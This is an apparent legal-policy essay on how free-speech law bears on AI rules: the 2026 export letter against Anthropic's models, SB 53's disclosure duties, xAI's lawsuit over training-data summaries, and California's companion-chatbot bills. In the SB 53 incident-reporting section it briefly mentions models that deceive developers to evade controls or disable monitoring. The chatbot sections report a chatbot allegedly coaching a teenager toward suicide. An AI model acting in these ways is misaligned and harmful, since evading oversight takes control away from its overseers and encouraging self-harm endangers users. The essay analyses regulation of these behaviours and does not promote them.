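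The government tried export controls on a frontier model in June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. A June 12 letter barred anyone abroad and foreign nationals in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, from accessing that model and the related Mythos 5. Brown (2026), in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, reports that Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had no immediate way to exclude only foreigners. The government gave a leading developer 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). The government later lifted the restrictions (CEPA).

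Lawyers questioned whether export law covered this. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* observes that export rules cover giving a particular item to someone, whereas Fable 5 was a service people could use from anywhere. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog doubts that access to a model is an export. It also points to an exception for software that is already widely available, which reflects First Amendment values.

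The letter had some of the same defects as the rules in *Bernstein*. According to Anthropic, it gave no specific details of the security concern, and Rozenshtein called it "standardless". If access to a model is protected expression, such a letter would be very hard to defend. A recent executive order had rejected mandatory licensing of new models, but the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the letter imposed it anyway, with less process than the order's voluntary system.

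Anthropic objected to the letter but said the government should be able to stop unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Brown doubts that Congress could write neutral rules for this, because he thinks any power to block models invites political favouritism. Courts have the same worry about licensing laws that give officials too much discretion, so they ask for standards that a judge can check.

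Informal pressure can be even harder to check. Whitford (2026) reports in *OpenAI limits model release following latest US government intervention* that OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models on June 26, 2026, at the White House's request. In August the White House announced that it had finished a framework for reviewing models before release but, according to Protect Democracy, declined to disclose it. A company can refuse a genuine request, and the Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats to make private companies suppress speech for them. But a developer that had just seen a competitor lose its newest model might reasonably wonder whether the request it received was also a threat.

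An approval statute would at least make the criteria public for developers and judges. In the safest version, the agency would judge models only by measured capabilities, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack without human help, and could not consider a model's opinions or its developer's politics. The statute would give the agency a short deadline, require it to prove the danger, and allow a quick appeal to a court.

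## Writing disclosure duties that courts will accept

SB 53 and the RAISE Act let a developer release almost any model, but they make it publish or report what it knows about the model's dangers. Because most of their duties are duties to speak, the most likely constitutional challenge is that they compel speech. Making a factory publish its opinion of a river raises a free-speech question that a ban on polluting the river does not. This exposure is a side effect of political bargaining. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) contrasts SB 53 with SB 1047, which would have set a performance standard for models, and calls the retreat to disclosure "political rather than technical".

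A state defending a disclosure law wants the court to treat the required statements as commercial speech, preferably the factual, uncontroversial kind reviewed under the lenient Zauderer test. Companies challenging such laws argue for strict scrutiny, and since 2018 they have won several of these arguments in the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California.

### From legal fees to hate speech

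Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. The state disciplined him for not mentioning that they might still owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld the duty to mention costs, reasoning that a business loses little when it has to add accurate facts to its advertisement. Lower courts later applied this reasoning to warnings and labels that had little to do with deceptive advertising. Sokhansanj and Arnold give the examples of cigarette warnings and country-of-origin labels on meat.

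The Supreme Court made the Zauderer test harder to rely on in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (NIFLA, 2018). California had required licensed crisis pregnancy centres, which oppose abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court refused to apply the test because abortion is controversial and the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own. It added that it was not questioning familiar health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products.

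Companies now often argue that a required disclosure is too controversial for the lenient test. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's warning about radiation from mobile phones because it did not force shops to take sides in a heated political dispute. Later panels rejected cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in fried potatoes, and for the weedkiller glyphosate, where the controversy was scientific. Experts also disagree about AI's dangers, but SB 53 lets each developer reach and word its own conclusions, while the cancer warnings would have made companies repeat a state-written conclusion that they rejected.

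California's AB 587, enacted in September 2022, covered social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Twice a year, each company had to tell the attorney general whether its terms of service defined these categories of content, and how:

- hate speech or racism
- extremism or radicalization
- disinformation or misinformation
- harassment
- foreign political interference

The legislature later added the distribution of controlled substances as a category. Companies also had to report how many posts they had flagged in each category and what they had done about them. A violation could cost up to $15,000 a day. In *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, law professor Eric Goldman counted at least 161 separate disclosures in the original law.

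In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith of the Ninth Circuit held that these reports were probably unconstitutional. California had called them a transparency measure, but Smith said the relevant question was "transparency into what?" When a company reports, in categories the state chose, whether it counts posts about election fraud as misinformation, it reveals its view on a contested political subject. Smith classed the reports as non-commercial speech because they were not advertisements and companies had no economic reason to write them. He therefore applied strict scrutiny, which California did not claim the law could satisfy.

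California also pointed out that a company without a policy on hate speech could simply say so. Smith found that this did not change the nature of the speech. A state that defended SB 53 only by saying that developers may write whatever they like would be making much the same argument, and would probably lose. The opinion is more helpful to the state where Smith accepted that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies may be commercial speech. X had also not appealed the duty to post its terms. A frontier AI framework resembles terms of service in that the company writes it and then applies it.

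Goldman agrees with the result in *X Corp.* but thinks the reasoning is vulnerable, because any disclosure can affect sales if customers read it. He would have relied instead on the pressure the reports put on platforms to change their editorial decisions. If other courts adopt his reasoning, SB 53 becomes easier to defend, since a duty to report on weapons tests puts little pressure on editorial decisions.

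A few weeks before *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit ruled in *NetChoice v. Bonta* on a California law about children's safety online. The law required businesses to assess the risks their services posed to children and explain how they would reduce them. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the court applied strict scrutiny because the law required businesses to "opine on" the risk that children would see harmful content. The court ruled against the requirement even though the assessments were confidential and the attorney general had to request them.

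The reports in *NetChoice* resemble SB 53's risk assessments, but the danger in *NetChoice* was content itself. If SB 53 had listed misinformation among its catastrophic risks, developers would have had to publish their views on one of the categories that led the court to rule against AB 587 in *X Corp.* Leaving misinformation out therefore protects SB 53's disclosure duties. Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, four months after *X Corp.*, so its drafters had a recent reason to avoid the subject, although SB 1047 had already left it out.

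### xAI's challenge to training-data summaries

AB 2013, another California law, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. It took effect on January 1, 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains that it covers free systems as well as paid ones, has no threshold for company size, and goes back to systems released in 2022. A summary must address twelve topics, including:

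- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number and types of data points
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information
- when the developer collected the data and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated

A summary can be quite general. OpenAI's summary groups its data into a few broad sources, such as public material and information from users, and gives the approximate year collection began.

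Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that xAI's main arguments are that the law takes trade secrets without compensation, is too vague, and compels speech based on content and viewpoint. xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the case.

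Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces much of the ruling. Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between competing models. For example, a customer might want to know whether a developer trained its model on certain medical data. He wrote that there was nothing political about that, even if some customers used the summaries to avoid models they thought biased.

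Bernal "might be inclined" to consider the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he noted that the Supreme Court had seldom applied the Zauderer test outside misleading advertising. He therefore used the stricter Central Hudson test, under which California has to show that the law demands no more than necessary. He considered it too early to decide whether the law meets that test. He wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, but an injunction requires a likelihood of success. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

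The ruling was a victory for California, but it shows that even a law about dates and quantities may not get the lenient test. xAI appealed, and the two sides disagree about both the test and the state's reason for wanting the information:

- xAI wants strict scrutiny. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it argues that California's only stated interest in the trial court was "consumer curiosity", which is not enough. It also says that even a partial list of sources would help its rivals.
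- California wants the lenient test. It says that the summaries help people compare systems and see where a model's biases or limitations might come from, and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speech against government regulation, supports California here. In its brief, described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that courts should be lenient towards laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

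Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that filed a brief for California, told Transformer that the courts would probably side with the state. But if the appeals court approves Bernal's choice of test, other companies will have a stronger basis for suing, and even unsuccessful lawsuits could delay new laws.

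Three Ninth Circuit judges heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. AB 2013 sets no clear limit, because a summary must include the twelve topics but is "not limited to" them. A drafter can avoid this problem by limiting the summary to the listed topics. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI, and AB 2013 remains in force.

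### What the legislative record can prove

xAI tried to use the history of AB 2013 to show that California really wanted to change what its chatbot Grok says. It quoted a legislative analysis that referred to "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". If the state's aim was to correct the political leanings of AI models, the law would look much more like censorship.

Judge Bernal was unpersuaded because the phrase came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill. No legislator had said it, and it was not in the statute. Nothing in AB 2013 required developers to report on bias or suggested a plan to influence their models' answers. However, California argued on appeal that the summaries help people find the sources of bias, which may give xAI a more official statement to quote.

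In *X Corp.*, the company also cited legislative history and statements by the attorney general. Smith considered the pressure AB 587 would put on platforms but held that it did not matter whether officials had intended it. He relied on a principle from *United States v. O'Brien*, the draft-card case, that courts do not strike down a law merely because legislators had a bad motive.

Findings that a legislature enacts in a law are riskier than a supporter's remarks. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court considered a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using pharmacy records in their marketing. In the law's findings, the legislature complained that the companies' sales messages were too effective. The Court cited those findings when it concluded that Vermont was targeting speech because the state disliked the message.

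A challenger to SB 53 could quote the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, which described chatbots' power to persuade as a danger to democracy. The quotation would probably carry little weight, since none of SB 53's duties concerns persuasion. The enacted findings in California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) refer to catastrophic risk, transparency and the need for developers to take due care. A drafter who wants to keep this advantage should leave bias and misinformation out of both the findings and the duties.

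Historians should be as careful with these records as Bernal was. A lobbyist's remark about bias does not show whether legislators wanted to control speech, and neither would a remark about censorship.

### Emissions data and climate-risk opinions

On November 9, 2026, nine days before the xAI hearing, the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about two California climate laws from 2023. Senator Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, wrote one of them, SB 253.

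SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report three types of greenhouse gas emissions. For a carmaker, Scope 1 includes emissions from the gas its factories burn, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 those from its steel suppliers and the people who drive its cars. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports the court's estimate that roughly 1,971 companies fall under SB 253 and 2,675 under SB 261.

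Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for a divided panel, which treated the requirements differently:

| Required report | Kind of speech | Test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Commercial | Intermediate scrutiny | Constitutional |
| Scope 3 emissions | Non-commercial | Strict scrutiny | Unconstitutional |
| Climate-related financial risks | Non-commercial | Strict scrutiny | Unconstitutional |

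Scope 1 and 2 reports contain facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority's comparison of these reports to "product warnings in capital markets". No company had to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The court did not decide whether the Zauderer test applied, because the requirement satisfied a stricter test. California also had evidence from studies that mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reports reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.

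Scope 3 reports cover other parties' emissions, so a company would have to collect figures from its suppliers or use industry averages. The court doubted that either would be accurate enough. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) adds that the state had no evidence connecting Scope 3 reports to lower emissions.

California had argued that SB 261 made companies report what they were doing about climate change, not what they thought about climate policy. According to Mondaq's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261*, the state's lawyer said that a company can disclose that the war in Ukraine threatens its supply chain without commenting on the war. The majority disagreed, finding that SB 261 required "subjective ideological assessments" because companies had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to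 judge how climate change should affect their business plans. They had to do this on a politically contested subject and within a framework that the state had set.

The court also thought that California had better options, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure or regulating emissions directly. The direct way to regulate a dangerous model is to require safeguards or forbid its release, as SB 1047 would have done. By the same reasoning, a judge applying strict scrutiny to SB 53 could hold that the state should have chosen the stricter law, even though that law might raise First Amendment problems of its own.

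*Sanchez* is a preliminary ruling. Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part, and either side could ask a larger group of judges to rehear the case. The trial court must also decide whether Scope 3 is severable, meaning the rest of SB 253 can survive without it. Unless a higher authority changes the ruling, the judges in xAI's case must follow it. That should help California, since a training-data summary mostly records what a developer has already done.

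Courts elsewhere may be more lenient. A challenge to the RAISE Act would probably go to the Second Circuit, which has applied the lenient Zauderer test to calorie counts on menus and to labels on lamps containing mercury. But Goldman notes that a federal trial judge in New York applied strict scrutiny to a state law on social media policies, so the RAISE Act is not certain to get the lenient test either.

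### SB 53, duty by duty

*Sanchez* suggests asking whether each disclosure duty requires facts or opinions, and whether they concern the company's own operations. The grades in this table are estimates of how likely a challenge is to succeed.

| Duty in SB 53 | Who receives the information | Closest comparison | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model facts | The public | Scope 1 emissions | Low |
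| Incident reports | The state | Scope 1 emissions | Low |
| Ban on false statements | Not applicable | Laws against misleading advertising | Low to moderate |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | The state | Children's risk reports | Moderate |
| Frontier AI framework | The public | Terms of service and climate-risk reports | Moderate |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | The public | Climate-risk reports | Moderate to high |

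#### Basic model facts

Every frontier developer's transparency report must give facts such as the model's release date, the languages it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on its use. These ordinary product details help a customer decide whether to use the model. They are less sensitive than the training-data summaries, which Judge Bernal already considered commercial speech. The burden is small because a developer can include them in a system card, the technical document that many companies publish with a new model.

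A statement of intended uses is slightly closer to opinion, but the developer decides what its product is for, and SB 53 does not require the developer to say whether those uses are good for society.

#### Incident reports

A report of a critical safety incident must give the incident's date, a short description, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Most of this is a record of what happened. The best defence of the requirement is that the state can't respond to an accident it doesn't know about. Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* notes that the reports are also exempt from California's public-records law. The company therefore does not have to criticise itself in public.

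Developers need more judgment to decide whether to report a model that deceives them to evade controls. They must report this if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Two engineers could agree on what the model did but disagree about whether it shows such a risk. A drafter could instead require a report whenever a model disables or evades monitoring outside a test, and leave the state to decide how serious the incident was. The state would then receive more reports of minor incidents.

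#### The ban on false statements

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so a state could safely punish a company that falsely told customers it had tested a model for weapons knowledge.

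The ban is harder to defend when the speech is not commercial. Suppose a chief executive writes in a newspaper that fears of AI-built weapons are absurd and that the company's model could never help anyone make one. That statement is partly a claim about a product and partly a contribution to a political debate. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, so a state can't assume it may punish every false statement.

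The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith helps the state defend the ban, but it does not protect a sincere opinion that a court finds unreasonable. A drafter could limit the ban to knowingly false statements of fact in advertising, contracts and documents the law requires, so that it would not cover the newspaper article.

#### Summaries of risks from internal use

Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries contain forecasts, and under *NetChoice v. Bonta*, keeping a risk report confidential does not exempt it from First Amendment review.

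Confidentiality still helps. In *X Corp.*, Smith worried that a platform would face a backlash from users and the public whatever it reported. A developer that reports only to emergency officials faces much less of that pressure. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of their money went to charity, but suggested that the state could publish the financial forms that fundraisers already had to file. The case supports the general idea that a state may collect information for regulatory purposes even where it may not make a company give that information to the public itself.

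#### The frontier AI framework

The framework combines facts with opinions. How a company protects unreleased weights and who makes its safety decisions are facts about its own operations. Setting the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities potentially catastrophic takes judgment, and SB 53 defines catastrophic risk. A challenger could compare this to AB 587, which required platforms to describe their policies in the state's categories.

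Defenders can reply that a framework is mainly a plan for conduct, which the company has to follow much as a chemical plant has to follow its written emergency plan. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out that a framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law does not require the developer to agree that catastrophe is likely or that AI needs more regulation. "More than 50 deaths" is also much less open to political interpretation than "extremism".

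#### Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments

The SB 53 duty most open to legal challenge requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, with each new frontier model. Like the climate-risk reports in *Sanchez*, these summaries predict events that may never happen, on a subject that divides both politicians and scientists. Some of the risks also depend on what other people do, since a model helps cause a biological attack only if somebody decides to carry one out. A challenger could therefore also compare the summaries to Scope 3 reports.

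The state's best answer is that the summaries describe tests of the developer's own product. If a developer asks its model 200 questions about dangerous viruses and the model answers 150 correctly, that result is a fact about the model, whatever anyone thinks of AI policy. SB 261 required companies to say how a global problem should shape their strategy, whereas SB 53 requires information about a hazard in the developer's own product, which is closer to a product warning. Stanford Law School notes that SB 53 neither defines an adequate assessment nor prescribes any tests, so the developer can describe its work in its own words.

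This freedom is a weakness under the Central Hudson test, which requires the disclosure to directly advance the state's interest. If every company uses different tests, readers may learn little from comparing the summaries. California also has no equivalent of the emissions studies, because nobody can count the AI catastrophes that published summaries have prevented. The state could instead collect cases in which outside experts found an error in a published assessment and the developer corrected it.

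If a court applied strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling interest, so the argument would be about narrow tailoring. California could point out that the duty covers only a few large companies and a short list of dangers. The challenger could say that leading developers already publish system cards voluntarily, or that the state could collect the summaries confidentially, as it does for risks from internal use. California would then need to explain why review by officials alone is not enough. It could answer that most people with the expertise to check these assessments do not work for the state.

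SB 53's redaction rules help with all the public documents. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. AB 2013 has no such provision, so xAI could argue that the law takes its trade secrets.

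### Asking for facts

Sokhansanj and Arnold published their drafting advice in June 2026, five months before *Sanchez*. They suggest that legislators should:

- ask for facts instead of judgments
- connect each disclosure to an AI product or service and how a company develops or uses it, especially where the information helps customers
- avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue

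One view is that a duty to disclose training-data sources is safer than a duty to assess possible bias in the data. The Ninth Circuit similarly distinguished emissions figures from climate-risk reports. *Sanchez* adds that a disclosure is safer if the information comes from the company's own operations.

These examples apply the advice to a frontier AI bill:

| Riskier wording | Safer wording |
|---|---|
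| Describe the risk that the model could help someone make a weapon | List the weapons-related tests the company ran, with their dates and results |
| Explain whether the model's safeguards are adequate | Describe the safeguards in place at release and how many simulated attacks they stopped |
| Predict how criminals will use the model | Report how many accounts the company closed for attempting to make weapons |
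| Discuss the model's effect on society | Delete the requirement |

The second recommendation needs some care, because SB 53 exists mainly to protect the public, including people who never use AI. Bernal found the training-data summaries commercial because customers could use them, and the *Sanchez* majority stressed investors' needs. A frontier bill's findings could state that hospitals and banks need test results to choose a model safely, and that insurers need them to set prices. The legislature should hear evidence from such organisations before enacting the findings, since the *Sanchez* court rejected as unsupported by the record California's claim that its climate laws would prevent deception.

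A severability clause also helps. In *X Corp.*, Smith noted that California courts normally preserve the valid parts of a law that has one. The clause works best if the bill puts basic facts, test results and risk judgments in separate subsections, so that a court can remove one without rewriting another.

Requiring only facts makes a disclosure law legally safer, but the disclosures are less informative. A score of 75 percent on a virology test means little to most readers without an explanation of whether it is dangerous, and a company could choose easy tests. The state can supply part of the explanation, because the First Amendment does not stop a government from publishing its own opinions. A bill could require developers to file their test results and have a state agency publish an assessment of them. The agency would need staff who understand frontier models well enough to disagree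 with their developers.

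## Putting chatbot child-safety rules in separate bills

In September 2025, California's legislature passed SB 53 and more than a dozen other AI bills. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) groups the others by subject, from pricing algorithms to altered photographs in property advertisements. Two of them dealt with companion chatbots, which simulate friendship, romance or other human relationships. On October 13, Governor Newsom signed one, SB 243, and within hours vetoed the stricter one, AB 1064 (Newsday, 2025).

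Both bills depend on what a chatbot says to a child. Adding their rules to SB 53 would have raised the free-speech problems that SB 53's definition of harm mostly avoids. But there is little evidence that legislators separated the subjects for that reason.

### What SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available to people in California, and are the same for companies of any size.

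The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. It also exempts video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

The law's treatment of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT is less clear. California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), an analysis written for the Assembly's vote, contrasts them with products marketed as companions, such as Replika. But the trade association TechNet complained that the definition still included them, and asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview is meeting a social need. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* also predicts uncertainty about general-purpose products. ChatGPT is probably covered, because the definition depends on what a chatbot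 can do and the business exemption applies only to bots used solely for business.

An operator must:

- tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service
- warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors
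- report its protocols and its number of crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027

If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the user is talking to AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

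Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. TechNet objected that a glitch could expose a company to lawsuits over a missed reminder. If a glitch cancelled one reminder for each of 10,000 children, the damages could in theory reach $10 million, although each child would have to show an injury caused by the missing reminder.

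Like SB 53, SB 243 became weaker in the first week of September 2025. Amendments removed independent audits and the three-hour reminders for adults, and added the exemptions for games and smart speakers. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, then withdrew its support and called the bill "little more than value signaling". The Assembly passed it 59 to 1 and the Senate 33 to 3, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*.

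### AB 1064 and the veto

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1064, and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sponsored it. The bill would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviours. California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) summarises them:

- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
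- offering therapy without professional supervision, or discouraging the child from getting help
- encouraging the child to hurt others or break the law
- having erotic or sexually explicit interactions with the child
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or wishes ahead of factual accuracy or safety
- putting user engagement ahead of these safeguards

The bill took its definition of a companion chatbot largely from a New York law. To meet the definition, a chatbot had to remember personal details, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a conversation about personal matters. According to the legislature's analysis, the definition included general-purpose chatbots that behave like companions, such as the version of ChatGPT that allegedly coached a California teenager, Adam Raine, to take his own life.

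A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association replied that no general-purpose model could meet the bill's standard. For example, a model that can give healthy-eating tips might foreseeably encourage a child's undisclosed eating disorder. The coalition predicted that companies would exclude everyone under 18.

Newsom agreed, writing in his veto message that the bill's restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He wanted teenagers to learn to use AI safely, including how to check its answers for bias and misinformation, and did not mention the First Amendment. He called the behaviours the bill targeted "abhorrent" and promised to work on another bill in 2026.

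### Why the chatbot bills carry more speech risk

The two chatbot bills and SB 53 differ in almost every respect that matters to a drafter.

| | SB 243 | AB 1064 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Self-harm, sexual content for minors, mistaking a chatbot for a person | Listed harms to children | Catastrophic risk |
| Regulated party | Operators of companion chatbot platforms | Operators of companion chatbots | Frontier developers, especially large ones |
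| Trigger | Offering the platform in California | Offering a child a chatbot that could foreseeably do something on the list | Training or releasing a frontier model |
| Enforcer | People injured by a violation | Attorney general, children and parents | Attorney general, and whistleblowers who suffer retaliation |
| Remedy | Court orders and damages | Civil penalties and damages | Penalties of up to $1 million, and damages for whistleblowers |

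One company can be subject to both kinds of law. OpenAI, for example, trains frontier models and also operates ChatGPT. SB 53 covers its tests of whether its newest model can help make a nerve agent. A teenager's conversation with ChatGPT about suicide falls under SB 243, and a single suicide is far below the threshold of harm in SB 53.

SB 243's notice that a chatbot is artificial is easy to defend because it states a plain fact about the operator's own product. The other notices are more debatable, since "take a break" is advice and the statement that companion chatbots may not suit some minors is a judgment the state has written for the company. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Brace for Regulatory Impact as CA Passes New AI Laws* (2025), by two lawyers whose firm represents technology companies, predicts that a compelled-speech challenge would depend on whether such notices are purely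 factual and uncontroversial. The annual reports are safer because they contain counts and procedures, not opinions about risks to children like those at issue in *NetChoice v. Bonta*.

The suicide protocol is the part of SB 243 most open to challenge as speech regulation. It is meant to keep a chatbot from producing content on a particular subject, and it applies to adults as well as children. A chatbot might refuse to help a novelist write a scene about a character's suicide. The crisis referral is easier to defend because it gives the user more information instead of less.

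States have more freedom to protect children from sexual material. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling minors sexual magazines that adults could lawfully buy. The Court did not extend this reasoning to violence in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when it struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The sexual-content rules in both chatbot bills therefore have better support in precedent than AB 1064's rule on encouraging violence, although a chatbot that urges a particular child to hurt someone is quite different from a game.

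AB 1064's rule about validation would have been the hardest to defend. To apply it, a court would have to decide what was true and whether the chatbot should have said so. The industry coalition's examples were a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real and a child who asks whether a sick parent will die. A kind answer to either question might break the rule by putting the child's wishes ahead of accuracy. The rule could also apply to a teenager's opinions about religion or politics, which would make the state a judge of contested ideas, as it was under AB 2839.

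The words "not foreseeably capable" made these problems worse, because a company could break the law by offering a chatbot that had never said anything harmful. A company's safest response would be to exclude minors, which would also cut them off from homework help and other harmless speech. Although it is uncertain whether a chatbot's output is itself speech, a court might still strike down such a law, since the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech.

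A drafter can reduce these risks by regulating features that work the same way whatever the conversation is about. Enforcing a daily time limit does not require anyone to judge what the chatbot says. Neither does enforcing a ban on all unprompted messages, which would cover the "I miss you" messages that some companion chatbots send to inactive users.

### What the separation achieved

Keeping the bills separate mattered most when they reached the governor. California's governor can strike individual spending items but must otherwise sign or veto a bill as a whole. If SB 53 had contained AB 1064's chatbot restrictions, which Newsom considered too broad, he would have had to accept them or veto a frontier AI bill for a second year.

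Separate bills offer a smaller advantage in court. SB 243 has a severability clause, and a combined law could have had one too, so a judge could have struck down the suicide protocol and kept the duty to report critical safety incidents. Separating the bills also doesn't prevent a ruling on one from being used against the other. If the Ninth Circuit held that SB 243's warnings require strict scrutiny, developers could cite that decision in a challenge to SB 53.

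Separate bills also let a group support one and oppose another. OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025 but supported a chatbot bill a year later. Tech Oversight California was still listed as a supporter of SB 53 in the month the Tech Oversight Project stopped supporting SB 243.

Yet the coalitions overlapped considerably. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53's registered supporters included Common Sense Media, ParentsTogether Action, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Parents Television and Media Council. The opposition also overlapped, since TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted changes to SB 53 and opposed at least one of the chatbot bills. Child-safety groups might therefore have supported a combined bill, but its opponents would have had more to attack.

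Separation has a drawback here too, because each bill needs its own definitions, which gives companies another opportunity to seek an exemption. Days before the final votes on SB 243, Amazon's Alexa speakers gained one. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to write other states' chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products.

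Dividing the subjects can also leave gaps or conflicts between laws. SB 243 guards against this by stating that its duties add to those under other laws, so an operator can't argue that complying with SB 53 is enough. Another 2025 law, AB 316, applies to both subjects. It prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from claiming as a defense in a civil lawsuit that the system caused the harm autonomously.

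### Whether anyone planned it

The people behind these bills knew about one another's work. Bauer-Kahan chaired the Assembly committee that examined SB 53 while promoting AB 1064. The same committee consultant, John Bennett, analyzed both SB 53 and SB 243. Senator Wiener voted for both chatbot bills, and Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, voted for AB 1064. When Newsom finished signing bills in October, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) listed SB 53 and SB 243 in the same announcement.

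Legislators could have known about the other bills without planning to divide the work among them. The committee's September analysis of SB 53 does not refer to SB 243 or AB 1064, or explain that child safety belongs in another bill. It mentions people forming intimate bonds with chatbots only as something that could make propaganda more effective.

The overlap between the two chatbot bills is better evidence against a plan, since leaders who were carefully assigning subjects would probably not have sent the governor both. Both bills dealt with self-harm and sexual content, but they defined companion chatbots differently. SB 243 applied its special protections only to users the operator knew were minors. AB 1064 would have required operators, from 2027, to treat users as children unless they reasonably determined otherwise.

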